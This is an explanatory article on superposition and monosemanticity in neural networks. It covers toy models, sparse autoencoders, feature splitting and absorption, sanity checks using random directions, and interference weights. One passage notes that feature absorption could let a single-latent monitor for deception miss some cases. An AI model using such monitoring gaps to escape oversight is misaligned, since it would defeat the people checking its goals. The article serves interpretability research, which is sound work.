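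Olah argues that there is a trade-off between composition and superposition. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the 2^n combinations, so n can be at most m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same layer can represent 2^m items. Ten neurons can therefore hold 10 features that combine freely or 1,024 items that never combine. Sparse features fall in between, because only a few occur at a time. On this account, a network has to trade generalising well against holding more features than neurons, although people sometimes credit distributed representations with both.

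One argument for sharing is that trained networks don't place their overlaps at random. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "dog" have an overlap of 0.5. A training step on a cat that moves a readout along w_cat then changes the readout's value for dogs by half as much, so the network learns something about dogs from a picture of a cat. This transfer helps when the features have something in common, but it is probably a mistake if the directions that happen to overlap are "cat" and "car". We can also describe the cat and dog directions as a shared "animal" direction plus a perpendicular part for each. Whether "animal" is a separate feature is partly a choice of description, so the distinction between composition and superposition is less sharp in a trained network than in the table.

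### Unseen combinations favour perpendicular directions

The six-direction layer shows that reuse works without overlap. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a version of a stronger claim, that overlap between the parts hinders generalisation. The paper considers a model that turns images into vectors, with a linear readout for each concept, such as colour or shape. The readouts are trained on only some of the possible combinations. They must classify every combination correctly, and assign the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set they learned from.

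When each concept has two values, these requirements force the vector to be a sum of one part per concept. The change in the vector when one concept switches value must also be perpendicular to the change for every other concept. The result holds for training sets with as few as k + 1 combinations of k concepts, namely one starting combination and k others that each differ from it in a single concept.

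Overlap can make a readout misclassify a combination it wasn't trained on, as in this two-dimensional example. The green circle is at (0, 0). Changing green to red adds (1, 0), and changing a circle to a square adds (0.6, 0.8), so the two changes have an overlap of 0.6. This places the green square at (0.6, 0.8) and the red square at (1.6, 0.8). A colour readout is trained on these three points, but not on the red circle. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, which is the vertical line halfway between the two squares, at 1.1 on the first axis. The red circle is at (1, 0), so the readout classifies it as green. If the shape change is (0, 1) instead, with no overlap, the boundary is at 0.5 and the readout classifies the red circle correctly.

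A readout perpendicular to the shape change would still classify all four pictures correctly, but training on these three pictures doesn't lead the network to it. When feature directions overlap, whether the network generalises depends on which combination is missing from training. If the red square had been missing instead of the red circle, training would have found a readout that works.

The theorem also limits how many concepts a model can combine in this way, because k perpendicular changes need at least k dimensions. A model therefore cannot reach the exponential capacity described in the previous section if its concepts must recombine freely under a linear readout.

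It is less clear how far this applies to real models. Uselis and colleagues examined CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models, and found that their vectors only partly decompose into a sum of parts, although the parts for different concepts were close to perpendicular. Models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation, and something else about the better models could explain both. The requirement that the probabilities never change with the training set is also very strict, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation.

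### Superposition can store memorised examples

If overlap alone produced generalisation, a network with features in superposition should not simply memorise its training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained Elhage and colleagues' toy network on limited data. Inputs had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and the hidden layer had two dimensions. They rescaled every input to length one and varied the number of training examples.

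With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations for those examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition, which suits memorised examples very well because only one is ever present at a time. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, the network largely ignored the rest, and individual examples no longer had their own directions.

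Between these extremes, adding data first raised the loss on new inputs and then lowered it. This is *double descent*, in which increasing the size of the dataset or model temporarily hurts performance. Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn both reproduced the pattern in comments published with the paper, and Hobbhahn also found it with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU.

Jermyn found that the switch from memorising examples to learning general features depended on how often features occur, but not on weight decay, which penalises large weights. Networks with very different sparsities all switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data. This makes sense, since a network needs to see a feature in several combinations before it can separate the feature from the examples that contain it. The rule held less closely in layers with more dimensions. The exact switching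 point is also uncertain, because the original networks learned general features from about 5,000 examples and Jermyn's from about 20,000, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference.

These networks illustrate a mechanism but give little evidence of how large its effect is. Every input has length one, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1, and the loss of the original networks peaked at about 1.01. The solution with general features is not much better than outputting zeros, since five features out of 10,000 account for about 0.05 per cent of an average input's squared length. But the experiment does separate superposition from generalisation, because the network used superposition in both regimes and the amount of data determined whether the features it stored were reusable. Memorised examples can also displace general features. When Jermyn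 repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, it replaced one of the five features in the pentagon.

### One concept in several languages

Language models offer some of the best evidence of reuse in large networks. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in the other languages too, so these features affect the answer.

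To see how common such features are, the researchers ran the model on paragraphs and their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Most of the sharing occurred in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language.

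All of this is composition in Olah's sense. "Small", "petit" and the Chinese word activate one feature because they mean the same thing, just as red circles and red squares activate one feature for red. The comparison counts features that several languages use, but does not show whether the directions of different features overlap. Reuse can even be visible in single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller open model, and finds neurons that track a word's meaning whatever the language. These neurons are in the early and middle layers, while neurons that track the language itself are most common near the end.

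*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained with different proportions of English and other languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated. This suggests that shared representations don't depend on a model translating everything into a dominant language, as English is in most training data.

Anthropic suggests that shared features could let Claude learn something in one language and apply it in another. This is plausible, and is the kind of generalisation we would expect from reusing features, but the experiments didn't test it. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact only in French, ask about it in Chinese, and check whether disabling the shared features stops it from answering.

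### Faster learning through a bottleneck

In one result, overlap between unrelated features, which have no common property to reuse, appears to speed up training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, used a *teacher–student* set-up, in which a fixed network supplies the correct outputs and a second network learns to reproduce them. The inputs had 1,024 sparse features, and the i-th feature occurred with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a. The teacher multiplied the i-th feature by 1/i^b, so later features also mattered less when b was above zero.

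In the baseline, every feature had its own dimension. The student then learned each multiplier separately, at a speed proportional to how often the feature occurred, so it learned common features early and rare ones very late. For most of training, the loss L fell with training time t as

L ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09 without compression. When Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions along random directions, α rose to about 1 whatever the values of a and b. Ten times as much training reduces the loss by about 90 per cent with compression, compared with 19 per cent without it.

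The proposed explanation for the speed-up is that each dimension of the narrow student mixes common and rare features, so the student learns the rare ones alongside the common ones instead of after them. At one point in mid-training, the baseline student had learned about 400 features and hardly started on the rest, while the narrow student was improving on all 1,024. Students that could adjust their directions had nearly the same exponents, so the random directions were not essential.

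The narrow student differed from the baseline in more than its overlap. It also had a learned offset and a ReLU at its output, and Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions. Their mathematical analysis of the linear case suggests why mixing would even out the learning speeds but doesn't explain the value of 1. A baseline with the same offset and ReLU would help separate their effects from those of overlap. The tenfold gain is also the most favourable case. According to their formula, the baseline already has an exponent of 1 whenever b = 1/2, for any value of a.

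The narrow student's advantage is temporary as well. Its limited capacity makes its loss level off above zero, while the full-width student's loss continues towards zero. Every training step also used fresh inputs from the same distribution, so the experiment had no limited training set to overfit and no new kind of input to generalise to.

Shi and colleagues treat this speed-up as a separate benefit that has been tested only narrowly, and note that nobody has established a comparable one in trained language models. In the literature they surveyed, they found no general result showing that superposition helps a network generalise, learn more from the same amount of data, or perform better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

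### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Another argument for neurons that respond to several things comes from neuroscience and starts from a weakness of the six-direction layer. Suppose a neuron must respond to red circles and blue squares but not to red squares or blue circles. This is easy in the nine-unit layer, where the neuron can put positive weights on two units, but impossible for a linear readout of the six-direction layer. The readout's values for the red circle and the blue square have the same sum as its values for the red square and the blue circle, so the first pair cannot both be above a threshold while the second pair are both below it. Such restrictions on what a readout can learn are part of the reason reuse helps it generalise.

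Neurons with *mixed selectivity*, which respond to combinations of a task's variables, can remove this restriction. As Shi and colleagues recount, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies across the conditions of a task. With more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate more groupings of the conditions. The coloured shapes show the same effect, since the nine combinations span nine dimensions in the nine-unit layer but only five in the six-direction layer. Rigotti and colleagues used resampling to enlarge a population of neurons recorded from the prefrontal cortex, and its estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum possible. A simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to one variable, stayed below the maximum.

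This is good evidence that mixing makes a population more flexible, but flexibility can work against generalisation. A readout that can separate the conditions in any way can also fit an arbitrary rule to the conditions it has seen, and the data then do little to determine how it responds to new ones.

Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which each neuron's response is a weighted average of its responses to two stimuli. In large populations with additive noise, this mixing reduced how accurately an estimator could recover the separate stimuli. In numerical comparisons, it reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling the ratio of variance to mean in their activity.

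The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Rigotti and colleagues asked how well a readout can classify combinations, and Orhan and Ma asked how well it can recover the parts. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli instead of each stimulus separately. Neither result applies directly to superposition in artificial networks. In Orhan and Ma's model, every variable has a value on every trial, so the variables are not sparse. Their analysis also covers only unbiased and linear estimators, which excludes the ReLU readouts of the toy networks.

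### When two things happen at once

Reusing directions can also create ambiguity when a network must represent two objects together. In the six-direction layer, a red circle beside a blue square gives w_red + w_circle + w_blue + w_square. A blue circle beside a red square gives the same sum, so no readout can distinguish the two scenes. The nine-unit layer avoids this problem because each scene activates a different pair of units.

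Vision-language models, which match pictures with text, make mistakes with unusual combinations of familiar objects and properties. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) suggests superposition as a cause. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model might mistake a red circle for a green square. The paper describes how to test this by measuring how strongly pairs of features share neurons and whether the model's image vectors confuse the same pairs. The six-direction layer mixes up which colour belongs to which shape even though all its neurons are monosemantic, so there may be another cause to rule out.

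A similar conflict arises between tasks. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have argued that sharing representations between tasks speeds up learning but limits how many tasks a network can do at once. Suppose a network sees the word "red" printed in green ink, and has to read the word aloud and press a button for the ink colour. If both tasks use the same units for colours, learning to recognise "red" for one task helps with the other. But when the network does both tasks at once, "red" and "green" are active together in those units, which don't indicate which colour each output should use. Separate units for each task would remove the conflict, but the network would have to learn the colours twice. Making each shared unit monosemantic would not help, because a unit that represents only "red" still doesn't indicate which task the red belongs to.

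## Why monosemantic features make a network easier to explain

The main argument for monosemantic features is that they make a network easier to explain, not that they improve its performance. A unit that represents only "red" may not help a network do two tasks at once, but a person who knows what the unit represents can work out why the tasks interfere with each other.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) starts from the number of states a layer can be in, which grows exponentially with the layer's width. Nobody can explain a network by going through its states one at a time. For example, a layer with 20 on-or-off features that combine freely has about a million states. Twenty descriptions cover all of them, provided that each feature has the same meaning and effect regardless of the other features.

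When a unit has one meaning, people can test its label. If a unit responds only to Arabic script, it should activate on new Arabic text and stay inactive on everything else, so a wrong label is easy to detect. People can rarely test descriptions of polysemantic neurons this way. One neuron in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and finding a fifth topic would hardly have been evidence against that description.

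Researchers could also count such units and use them in causal explanations, such as that one feature turned on and made certain words more likely. Bricken and colleagues say that, for this to work, people must be able to describe which inputs turn each unit on and what changing the unit does, and the two descriptions must fit together. The units must also account for a large part of what the layer does. With such units, researchers could monitor a network for a worrying feature, or show that the network used a property to reach a particular answer.

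Training a network to have monosemantic neurons turned out to be difficult. Bricken and colleagues tried forcing very few neurons to be active at once, which removed superposition but left neurons polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. They therefore left the network as it was and looked for monosemantic units in its activations afterwards.

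### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It usually has many more units, called *latents*, than the layer has neurons. For each activation vector h, it computes a value for every latent j:

z_j = ReLU(e_j·h + b_j)

It then tries to rebuild h from these values:

ĥ = c + Σ_j z_j u_j

The value of latent j, z_j, depends on the activations along e_j and an offset b_j. The latent adds z_j times the unit vector u_j to the reconstruction. The vector c is the same for every input. Apart from c, the second formula is the linear representation hypothesis with estimates in place of the unknown feature values and directions. Ideally, each z_j approximates some feature's value f_i, and u_j approximates that feature's direction w_i.

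Training adjusts e, b, u and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the *sparsity penalty*. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild the activations by copying the neurons, which would make the network no easier to explain. The penalty discourages this because it increases with the total activation of the latents. Suppose the direction for "the text is in French" has a component of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. For a French text, copying those neurons takes a total activation of 10, while one latent that points along the French direction takes only 1.

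The encoder uses an offset and a ReLU to remove small amounts of interference from overlap, much as the toy networks did. A latent can also read along one direction and write along another, so reading along e_j can avoid interference that reading along u_j would pick up.

Researchers choose the number of latents, known as the *dictionary size*, and the strength of the penalty, λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, BatchTopK SAEs do this across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.

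This objective does not measure meaning or what the network later does with the activations, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature. But this also makes the checks more convincing, because if a latent affects the network's output in a way that fits its apparent meaning, the objective did not reward that match.

### From one layer to a production model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried the method on a language model with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

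One latent responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. The Arabic share of these active tokens rises from 25 per cent where the latent is barely active to 98 per cent where it is strongly active. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron is equivalent to this latent. Its direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

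The researchers had picked this latent because it was easy to test, so they also scored a wider sample. One of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater used examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic on their strongest examples. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude described each unit and used the description to predict which next tokens the unit would favour. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

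These results left open whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The share of *dead* latents, which never turned on in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2 per cent in the smallest SAE to 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

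One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. For this latent and three others, a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 activations per latent matched the latent's description. It rated strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions and weak ones as less consistent. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest several causes for the weaker matches, including flaws in the SAE and interference between directions that are not perpendicular.

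They also refined a latent's name by testing it, which nobody could do for the citations-and-Korean neuron. The latent was active on a misspelt variable in a Python program. It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages but not to a misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so "typo in code" was too narrow. In the end they described it as representing a broad variety of errors in code, and noted that other latents probably represent further kinds of error.

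By 2026, researchers had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and released hundreds of others for open models. Shi and colleagues place SAEs in one of four families of methods for recovering features. The other three are probes for a property named in advance, *transcoders*, which imitate what part of a network computes instead of only rebuilding its activations, and methods that split the weights into components. Shi and colleagues find that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. However, SAEs have done poorly in several practical comparisons. The objections below concern whether latents are the units that the argument for monosemantic features needs.

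### Split and absorbed features

An SAE may divide one feature among several latents, which is called *feature splitting*. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, they found three. One seemed to respond mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded some of the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, they found many more for base64.

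Splitting can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for. It hardly affects naming, because "base64 digits" is as good a name as "base64", but it makes counts less meaningful, since the number of base64 features depends on the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network has clusters of similar features and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, researchers would not need to find one correct dictionary size, because each size would give a valid summary at its own level of detail. But the levels do not form a neat tree, since latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

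*Feature absorption* is more damaging to explanation. A latent appears to track a property but stays off on some inputs that have it, because a latent for something narrower is active instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to the sparsity penalty. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations containing four features with perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present, just as a word can be *short* only when it starts with S.

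The arithmetic shows what went wrong. The parent was on for 25 per cent of inputs and the child for 5 per cent, so the parent occurred alone on 20 per cent. Each active feature had the value 1. Compare a dictionary that matches the true features with one that absorbs the parent into the child's latent:

| | Matching dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the parent's latent | w_parent | w_parent |
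| Direction of the child's latent | w_child | (w_parent + w_child)/√2 |
| Latent values when only the parent is on | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values when both are on | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average total activation | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, because √2 times the child latent's direction in the absorbing dictionary is w_parent + w_child. The absorbing dictionary needs less total activation, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The encoder can easily produce the required values, with ReLU(w_parent·h − w_child·h) for the parent latent and ReLU(√2 w_child·h) for the child latent. The trained SAE learned this arrangement. Its parent latent represents "parent but not child", which nobody would choose to name as a feature of the data.

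The true features in this example do not overlap, but the absorbing latents have an overlap of 0.71. Someone who saw only the latents might conclude that the network stores the parent and child in overlapping directions, even though the SAE created the overlap.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1). But it stayed off for "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent overlapped with the starts-with-S direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent did, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Turning off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but this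 effect disappeared when they first removed the latent's starts-with-S component.

The label "short" was therefore accurate but incomplete, and "starts with S" failed without warning in some cases. Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested on a language model, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve it. Someone using one latent to monitor a model for deception could miss the cases that have a more specific latent. Combining several latents helps, and so does a linear probe, which beat the best single latent in every SAE they compared for this task. But a probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of, so SAEs seem better suited to discovering features than to detecting them reliably.

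Latents may be too narrow for human concepts even without absorption. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared latents with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-annotated knowledge base. Only about 1 per cent of these units had a single latent that recovered them almost completely, and most needed more than six latents from different layers. The search chose the best-fitting combination for each unit, and it had more ways to fit a unit with several latents than with one. Even so, the results suggest that a meaning can be split across several latents even when each latent has only one meaning.

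### Different dictionaries, different latents

If latents are parts of the network and not products of the SAE, a second SAE should find them again. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the latents depended heavily on the SAE's settings and random starting weights. In the title of one, Paulo and Belrose (2025) state that SAEs "trained on the same data learn different features". A causal account made of such latents might change whenever someone retrains the SAE.

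Bricken and colleagues give the best reply, because they changed both the network and the SAE. They trained two language models that differed only in their random seeds, and a separate SAE on each. For each latent from one model, they found the latent from the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons instead. The two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91. So at least some latents reflect something that both models learned from the data.

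Half the latents had a weaker match than the median of 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the two SAEs may have split features differently, or that the two models may have learned different features. They compared small one-layer models, so their results do not show how many latents would reappear in a large model. It seems reasonable to trust a latent more if it appears in several SAEs, and to be wary of any conclusion that depends on a complete list of features.

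Hu and colleagues report that more "stable" latents are more monosemantic. Their stability score measures whether the latents' directions are different enough to tell apart, not whether the latents are stable under retraining. If at most K latents are active at once, different combinations remain distinguishable when no two directions overlap by more than 1/(2K − 1), as measured by an inner product adjusted to the dictionary. For K = 20, the limit is about 0.026. Real dictionaries rarely meet such a strict limit for every pair and every input, so the score measures how close they come.

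Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, this score had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.71 with how consistent people found the latents' meanings. The correlation was positive within each of the eight pairings of model and dataset, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93. This supports the idea that latents with less overlap, relative to how many are active together, are easier to interpret. It is weaker evidence that reducing overlap makes latents easier to interpret, because the SAE designs differ in other ways that could affect both overlap and interpretability.

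### How well do random directions score?

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has found the right directions, because nobody has a list of a real network's features. Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial activations whose features they knew. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features.

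When every feature was equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the features could be recovered. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, and all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

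This test is demanding because the features are crowded. With random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.1, so 20 active features cause interference of about 0.45 in a plain readout, compared with a signal of about 1. Larger networks may be less crowded, but the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations reasonably well from the wrong features. Rare features are also the ones a safety researcher might most want to find.

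Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, fixing or constraining some of the directions. In one version, they fixed the output directions u_j at random values. In another, they fixed the input directions e_j, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a third, they trained the output directions but kept each one's overlap with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

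The third version performed nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. In a test where a language model used a latent's description to predict which texts activate it, one design scored 0.88 with restricted directions and 0.90 without. Another design explained 79 per cent of the variance with the restriction and 85 per cent without it. The restricted SAE did as well as the ordinary one, or slightly better, on a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving other facts alone.

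However, a direction can change a lot and still keep an overlap of 0.8 with its random starting point. If it has length one, it can also have an overlap of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have an overlap of only about 0.02, and none of 73,728 random directions is likely to come close to an overlap of 0.6 with the target. The restricted SAE could therefore learn a great deal about the network's features.

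The fully fixed versions are a better test of random directions, and they did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance, and scored about 0.6 for editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But random output directions matched the ordinary SAE's score of 0.70 at detecting a concept, such as a text's language or topic, from a single latent. Random input directions still scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

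Each of these SAEs was only partly random, and the parts that were free to learn could compensate for the parts that were not. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs". A high score for readable or predictive latents means little until someone compares it with the score of a partly random SAE. The gap between fully trained and partly random SAEs in reconstruction and editing is evidence that learned directions capture something about the network, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

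### A readable label does not show use

A latent can have a good description without affecting what the network does. Activations reflect regularities in the data as well as the network's own processing, and an SAE that reconstructs them will pick up both. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from a feature being present in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

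Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model to test how much the data alone could explain. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Training had evidently given the original model structure that an SAE could detect. The comparison is useful evidence about the SAE as a whole, but it does not show that the model uses any particular latent.

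If a latent is named only from the inputs that activate it, the effects of changing its value are an independent check on the name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues named a code-error latent in this way. When they forced it to a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet reported an error in a program that had none. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug.

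These interventions set latents to several times their natural maximum, up to ten times for the bridge latent. They show that the model responds to the direction in the expected way. They are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the latent at ordinary strengths, where other latents may have some of the same effects. Turning a latent off on inputs where it is naturally active tests this reliance more directly. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent, and Chanin and colleagues did it for the "short" latent and found a role that its label did not cover.

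### Connections with no function

Even a complete set of well-named features would not explain a network without the connections between them. When features share directions, many of these connections exist only because of the overlap. The first sign of this in *Towards Monosemanticity* was that some pairs of latents were active at similar times but had poorly correlated effects. The activity of the Arabic latents in the two models had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair, which responded to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative correlation in effects. Both latents strongly raised the score of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects on every other token looked like noise.

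*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), offers an explanation. If a feature has direction w_i and a later part of the network reads the activations along a vector v, the strength of the connection between them is v·w_i. In the earlier example, the French and law features have an overlap of 0.3. Suppose a later unit reads along the French direction to make French words more likely. The French feature connects to this unit with strength 1, as it should. But the law feature also connects to it with strength 0.3, only because the two directions overlap, so English contracts make French words slightly more likely.

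Connections like the one from law to French words are *interference weights*. They are part of the network and affect its output, but they don't reduce its loss and often increase it. Perfectly monosemantic latents would not remove them, because identifying the features does not change their directions in the network. A network with perpendicular feature directions would not have interference weights.

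Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where the right answer is known. They treated the model as a network whose task is to copy each feature to the next layer. The connection strengths between features form the matrix U = WᵀW. Only the diagonal entries, which connect each feature to itself, have a function. The other entries are the overlaps between the directions of different features.

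With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this table has 100 useful entries and 9,900 that exist only because the features overlap. If all the directions have length one, the squares of the useful entries add up to 100. The bound given earlier for crowded layers implies that the squares of the other entries add up to at least 100 × 80/20 = 400. Most of the table is therefore interference, even if each interference weight is small.

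Olah and colleagues trained two such networks with different random seeds and compared their connections. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful connections agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not agree. The two Arabic latents show a similar pattern, which supports the idea that the scattered effects of real latents are largely interference.

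In this simple model, a researcher could separate useful connections from interference weights by ignoring small connections. This doesn't seem to work in real networks, since the base64 latent's useful and useless effects overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the problem with a network that had to compute new features from old ones through a sparse table of connections. The network had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and some of its useful connections were weaker than some of its interference weights.

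Removing each connection and measuring the change in loss would identify the useful ones, but this would take too much computation for a large model. Two layers with a billion features each would have 10¹⁸ possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues tried signs of usefulness that take less computation, such as a connection's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These signs missed many useful connections, but did much better when judged by the share of the useful connections' total effect on the loss that they captured. They had tested this only on toy models.

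Even dividing connections into useful and useless ones may be too simple. Suppose a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Olah and colleagues use this case to argue that the weights of a crowded network may not be a sum of separate parts that each belong to one feature.

For now, researchers at Anthropic mostly avoid interference weights by explaining one input at a time. Their *attribution graphs* trace how the features active on a particular prompt lead to the answer. If 300 features are active in each of two layers, there are at most 90,000 connections to consider, and inactive features can be ignored. A global account would also have to cover inputs that nobody has examined, so it would have to include every connection that could matter.

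Olah and colleagues think such an account may be possible only if interference weights can be safely ignored, since otherwise it would consist mostly of connections that exist only because features are crowded together. They suspect these weights can be ignored when judging whether a model has the goals its developers intended, because training had no reason to create them. They are not fully convinced, and they ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary. Interference weights do change a network's output, so an account that leaves them out may correctly describe what the network learned to do but still be wrong about its behavior on some inputs.

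## When overlap helps and when it harms

The features in Olah and colleagues' toy network are independent, so one active feature gives no information about the others, and the interference weights have no function. But many real features are related. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so a connection between the two could improve a network's guesses. On the third view of sharing, whether overlap helps or harms depends on how often the features are active together, how they are correlated, whether the overlap is positive or negative, the readout's threshold, and whether the input resembles the training data.

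### One overlap, different effects

Suppose a readout detects mentions of Christmas in a text by measuring how far the activations point along the Christmas direction. It reports a mention if the result is above 0.35. Several other features each overlap with that direction by 0.3 and have the value 1 when active.

| Active features | Signal | Interference | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
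| One unrelated feature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Correctly off |
| Two unrelated features | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Wrongly on |
| A weak Christmas feature alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Wrongly off |
| A weak Christmas feature and December | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Correctly on |
| December and snow, but no Christmas | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Wrongly on |

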